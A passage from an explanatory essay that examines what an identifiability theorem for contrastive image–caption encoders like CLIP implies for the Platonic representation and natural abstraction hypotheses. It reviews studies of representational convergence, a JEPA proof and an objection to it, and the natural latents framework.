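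Chen and colleagues' own measurements also suggest that the text encoder's outputs for correct and altered captions differ somewhat. They measured how easily a classifier can separate the two sets of outputs, on a scale that normally runs from 0 (inseparable) to 2 (perfectly separable). The values were about 1.0 for all three kinds of alteration, and between 1.84 and 1.91 after training with altered captions as false partners. The researchers take the lower values as a sign of pseudo-optimal encoders. By the usual definition, however, a value of 1.0 means that the classifier is right about 75% of the time, while identical outputs would give 50%. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) likewise locates the problem in the comparison between image and text, where CLIP tends to treat a caption as an unordered set of concepts. It therefore confuses an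 orange square and a blue triangle with an orange triangle and a blue square.

A simpler explanation may be that ordinary training rarely tests word order. A random batch seldom contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so an encoder can ignore the order and still match nearly every image with its caption. Its loss is then low but not minimal, and the theorem applies only at the exact minimum.

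Results from modified training support this. Chen and colleagues trained TripletCLIP, a CLIP variant that already learns from altered captions, with additional captions that had been altered twice in succession. For models trained on the 12 million web pairs, this raised the average score on tests with swapped, replaced and added words from 74.45 to 76.51. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports that a different training method improved on the original CLIP by 21.9% on a test of word order and 14.4% on a test of relations. CLIP models can evidently learn much more about order and relations than they do from standard training.

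Nobody can run the R² test on CLIP itself, because the true factors behind hundreds of millions of web images are unknown. Human labels such as the 146 concepts are the nearest substitute, but a low score on a label could mean either that the encoder discarded a real factor or that the label doesn't correspond to one. The simulations avoid this problem because their factors are known. In the continuous versions, the factors also largely satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The simulations show that training can recover shared factors under these conditions, but with far fewer factors and much simpler mixing functions than those behind photographs and captions.

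## What the theorem says about the Platonic representation and natural abstraction hypotheses

Two hypotheses predict that separately trained systems will arrive at the same description of the world. The *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in a paper of the same name, is that neural networks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways, whatever their training task and whether they learn from images or text, and that they are converging on a statistical model of the reality behind the data. The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed, is the broader claim that a wide variety of minds and learning systems will converge on the same summaries of the world, such as "tree" or "temperature".

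Huh and colleagues tested their hypothesis on matching images and captions from Wikipedia. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models. For each pair, they measured what fraction of the image's ten nearest neighbours among the vision model's outputs were also among the caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model's outputs. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or one or two neighbours in ten. That is well above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance for the benchmark's 1,024 pairs, but far from complete agreement, which would score 1.

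### A contrastive argument for one geometry

Huh and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. They imagine a world made up of a sequence of discrete events. Each modality records every event without loss, in its own one-to-one code. A contrastive learner sees two observations and judges whether they occurred close together in time or come from unrelated moments. At the optimum, the dot product of the two outputs equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the observations:

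PMI(a, b) = ln [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a nearby pair consists of a and b. If a and b each make up 10% of observations and 5% of nearby pairs consist of a and b, their PMI is ln(0.05/0.01), or about 1.6.

A one-to-one code only renames the events, so these probabilities are the same in pictures and in words. The image learner and the text learner therefore end up with the same table of dot products, apart from the constant. The constant cancels out of the distances between outputs, so the two sets of outputs differ at most by a rotation, reflection or shift.

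This argument holds only if every modality carries all the information about the world. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real modalities do not, and give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in an image. They suggest that the information lossy modalities share limits how closely they can align. In line with this, the representations of language models aligned more closely with those of vision models when the captions were more detailed.

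The theorem of Daunhawer and colleagues is better suited to this situation because it lets each modality have factors of its own. Consider two teams that each train an image encoder and a caption encoder on the same kind of pairs. If full recovery holds, the first team's encoders compute h(c) and the second team's compute k(c), where c is the content and both functions are invertible. Undoing h and then applying k translates the first team's outputs into the second team's, and undoing k and then applying h translates them back. With only local recovery, translation can fail. For example, if the second team's encoders wrap the content and the first team's do not, the first team's outputs can be translated into the second's but not back.

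The theorem covers only encoders trained together on paired data. Training directly optimizes an image encoder and a caption encoder to agree, so their agreement is not evidence that models converge without being trained to. The Platonic representation hypothesis also makes the more surprising claim that vision models trained without captions converge with language models trained without images. The theorem does not apply to those models.

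### Equal information, different distances

Even when full recovery holds, the theorem does not determine the distances between outputs. Suppose the first team's outputs are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1. The second team's encoders produce the same outputs but rotate each point around the centre by an angle of 20r², where r is its distance from the centre. Each thin ring rotates as a whole, so areas do not change and the outputs are still evenly spread. Both of the second team's encoders apply the same twist, so matching images and captions still get identical outputs. (The theorem uses a square instead of a disc, but the one-to-one map from disc to square in the earlier counterexample carries the construction over.) Both teams' encoders are therefore optimal, and because the twist is invertible, they contain exactly the same information.

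The first team's encoders place two points on the same ray from the centre, at radii 0.70 and 0.72, 0.02 apart. The twist turns them by 9.80 and 10.37 radians, which leaves them about 0.40 apart. It also changes which points are nearest neighbours, because near radius 0.7 it stretches a small circle into an ellipse almost 400 times as long as it is wide. In a very large sample, only about 6% of a point's nearest neighbours there would be the same for both teams, and a stronger twist would lower that percentage.

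Nothing suggests that training produces such twists. But the objective does not penalise them, so any agreement about distances or neighbours must come from something the theorem leaves out, such as the networks' bias toward simple functions. Huh and colleagues cite this bias as one reason to expect convergence.

### What survives recalibration

The evidence for convergence consists of comparisons between distances or neighbours, some of which give large models higher scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such reasons. When outputs have many dimensions relative to the number of samples, even unrelated outputs look similar on several common measures. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more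 chances of a high score.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images many times and recomputed the best match after each shuffle. They then rescaled the scores so that zero is roughly the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed and the maximum is still 1. If that threshold is 0.25, for example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between the language models' capability and linear CKA, a global measure that compares the similarities among all samples at once, from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which compares two sets of outputs after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For shared nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. As capability increased, the paired models' representations became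 more alike in which samples were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues conclude that representations converge on local neighbourhoods, and present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the distinction between relations and distances matters more than the one between local and global structure. The researchers compared the shortest networks of links that connect all samples, ignoring the lengths of the links, and found that agreement on these global networks also grows with model size. They then gave shared links less credit when the two models disagreed about their length. When a mismatch of about 10% cut the credit to 37%, neighbour agreement kept 39% of its original value. When a 1% mismatch cut the credit as much, neighbour agreement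 kept 5.8% and agreement on the global networks kept 5.5%. A test this strict would lower almost any score, so the more informative finding is that agreement also rose less with model size.

Both conclusions are in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a shortest network always includes the link from each sample to its nearest neighbour. These links make up about 88% of those the models share, so the global comparison mostly repeats the local one. They also find that correcting for the choice of the best layer can remove a global trend. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the model, corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language model. Global convergence is therefore still an open question, while agreement on near neighbours has held up under every correction so far. The theorem does not guarantee even this local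 agreement, as the twisted disc shows.

### A theorem for encoders that train apart

Reizinger and colleagues argue that identifiability theory can explain convergence. If every optimum recovers the same factors up to a simple transformation, networks that reach an optimum must resemble one another. They cite such a proof for ordinary classification, where training recovers the factors of a simple model up to a linear map. They suggest that networks with different objectives look alike partly because many of these objectives are versions of the same cross-entropy loss.

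Reizinger and colleagues do not think the theory explains practice yet. It assumes unlimited data and completed training, and it does not account for initialisation or the course of training. It also does not explain dimensional collapse, in which a network fails to learn some of the factors. Since the representations of networks with this problem cannot match those of networks without it, they infer that the Platonic hypothesis can be true only of some models.

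*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) presents a theorem that covers encoders trained separately. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give paired inputs similar outputs, as in contrastive learning, but it keeps the outputs from all becoming equal by constraining their overall distribution instead of using mismatched pairs. The image encoder trains only on pairs of images, and the text encoder only on pairs of texts.

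The theorem assumes a finite set of world states and that each observation determines its state. The image pairs and text pairs must link the same states with the same probabilities, and the optimal encoder must be unique up to rotation. Under these conditions, all optimal image and text encoders agree up to a rotation. The proof uses the fact that each image or text determines a state to rewrite both encoders' problems in terms of states, which makes them the same problem.

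The result depends mostly on the uniqueness condition, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose there are four equally common scenes, two of beaches and two of streets, and an encoder with one output, which must have mean 0 and variance 1. In 90% of pairs, both members are beaches or both are streets. Within each kind of pair, matched or mixed, all combinations are equally likely. The loss is the average squared distance between the outputs for the two members of a pair. An encoder that outputs 1 for beaches and −1 for streets gives different outputs to the members of 10% of pairs. Their squared distance is 4, so the loss is 0.4. An encoder that groups each beach with one of the streets separates half of all pairs and has a loss of 2. The best encoders separate beaches from streets and differ only in sign. In general, Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness for an encoder with k outputs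 when the k-th strongest pattern of links between states is strictly stronger than the next, a condition called a *spectral gap*.

Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects that the gap disappears when both members of every pair show the same state. In the example, every beach photograph would be paired with another photograph of the same beach. Both groupings then have zero loss, so the image encoder could learn one and the text encoder the other. Their outputs would be uncorrelated, and changing the sign of one output would not fix this. Li shows that this failure can occur with only three states and one output. With 60 states and eight outputs, the optimal encoders form a 436-dimensional space, and rotations account for only 28 of those dimensions.

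The example confirms the objection for pairs that share the same state. As Li accepts, it does not refute the theorem, because the theorem assumes uniqueness and its formal statement allows pairs of different but related states. But Balestriero and LeCun describe the ideal pair as two observations of one scene, and most of their experiments use several descriptions of the same image. If those descriptions determined the state, the theorem would not apply.

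Real captions may partly avoid the problem because they leave things out. "A dog on a beach" fits many photographs, so it can link different scenes and make some links stronger than others. Li's analysis of incomplete observations gives a unique optimum, up to rotation, when there is a gap of this kind. But images and texts leave out different things, so the two encoders may reach different optima. Balestriero and LeCun do not seem to have published a reply by early December 2026. They already state in their paper that none of their experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly, that real modalities lose information, and that the uniqueness proof does not cover the loss used in training.

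Li's objection and the twisted disc both arise because the 2023 theorem assumes content is exactly equal in both members of a pair, so the pairs carry no information about which contents are close to each other. Huh and colleagues' learners obtain a geometry because they train on pairs of different events. The theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, since its paired factors scatter around one another and its encoders preserve angles.

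### Is content a natural latent?

Wentworth's 2021 essay *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three claims: that the information about a system that matters far away fits into a short summary, that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and that many kinds of minds learn roughly the same summaries. The identifiability theorem bears mostly on the third.

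In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell give conditions under which a summary must carry over from one mind to another. A *natural latent* of two observations is a variable that can be read from either observation alone (*redundancy*) and that leaves the observations independent once it is known (*mediation*). For two long runs of flips of the same coin, the coin's bias nearly satisfies both conditions. Either run is enough to estimate the bias almost exactly, and someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about one run from the other.

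These two properties make translation possible. Suppose two minds make the same predictions about the observations. The first uses a variable N that satisfies redundancy, and the second uses a variable M that satisfies mediation. Given M, the value of N read from the first observation is independent of the value read from the second. Since these are the same value, N is independent of itself given M, which is possible only if M determines N. If both variables have both properties, each determines the other.

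We can compare this with the theorem by treating the image and its caption as the two observations. Daunhawer and colleagues do not mention natural latents, and Wentworth and Lorell do not appear to have made the comparison, so the comparison here is inferred from the definitions.

Content satisfies redundancy exactly, because the model assumes that both mixing functions are invertible. It satisfies mediation only if style adds no further dependence between image and caption. In the teapot example style does add some, because the hue in the image helps to predict the colour word even when the teapot's shape and position are known. If the caption says "green" or "blue" equally often and the hue determines which, the image provides one bit of information about the caption that the content does not.

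Adding the image's style to the variable would restore mediation, but redundancy would then fail because the exact hue can't be recovered from the caption. The argument that the encoders' outputs don't depend on style applies to any smooth function computable from either observation, so every such function depends only on content. By the argument about M and N, a smooth natural latent must also determine the content. Content is therefore the only candidate, up to an invertible rewriting, and it qualifies only when style adds no link between the image and the caption. Wentworth and Lorell also allow the conditions to hold approximately, so content is an approximate natural latent if the link through style is weak.

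The natural latents result guarantees translation between any two minds that make the same predictions and use natural latents, but it does not show that a given learning system will use them. The identifiability theorem instead starts from a particular training objective and describes what its optima contain.

### Shared world or shared training

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that systems can also converge because people train them in similar ways. Developers often aim for systems that reason like people, and they favour designs that run well on the available hardware. Both could make models alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. The shared cross-entropy losses that Reizinger and colleagues point to are another feature of training that could make models alike.

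Balestriero and LeCun's experiments separate some of these causes. They trained three text encoders, each with 109 million parameters, on the texts accompanying 940 million web images and compared them with a vision model on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. The encoder that learned from pairs of texts about the same image reached a neighbour agreement of 0.184. One that predicted the next word reached 0.111, and one that paired two corrupted copies of a single text reached 0.088. The best language model they tested, with 72 billion parameters, reached 0.154. All three encoders learned from the same texts, so the training task accounts for the differences in their scores. The three encoders still scored far above chance, as expected if the texts also carry shared information about the world.

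The highest score also depends on where the texts came from. An image-captioning model with a CLIP vision component generated two of the three texts for each image. The text encoder was not trained on images, but it was trained on descriptions from a system that already connected images with language. In a smaller test, removing the captioning model's texts reduced agreement from 0.107 to 0.060. A fourth full-scale training run, with a different setting for one part of the loss, reached only 0.121.

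The identifiability theorem assumes that true factors exist, so neither hypothesis can use it as evidence that they do. The theorem supposes that a fixed set of variables generated the data and that some of them are exactly equal in both members of each pair. It also assumes that the variables divide into content, style and modality-specific factors, though it does not require one correct list of coordinates. Huh and colleagues mention a weaker reading of their argument, in which an event is only a label that connects observations and has no further physical meaning. Wentworth and Lorell make a similarly weak assumption, because they define natural latents through the probabilities of the observations.

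Which factors count as content also depends on how the data are paired. Lighting affects only the image when an image is paired with a caption, but it would count as content in a pair of photographs taken under the same lamp. Balestriero and LeCun observed an effect of this kind with video. An image encoder trained on different frames of a clip agreed better with text encoders than one trained on crops of a single frame. The encoder trained on crops agreed better with DINOv2, a vision model that also learned from crops (0.144, compared with 0.132 for the encoder trained on frames).

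The theorem supports the Platonic hypothesis's claim of convergence only for networks whose training pairs share the same factors. The natural abstraction hypothesis covers minds with different senses and goals, so it also requires that the observations such minds connect usually have the same factors in common. The theorem provides no evidence for that premise.
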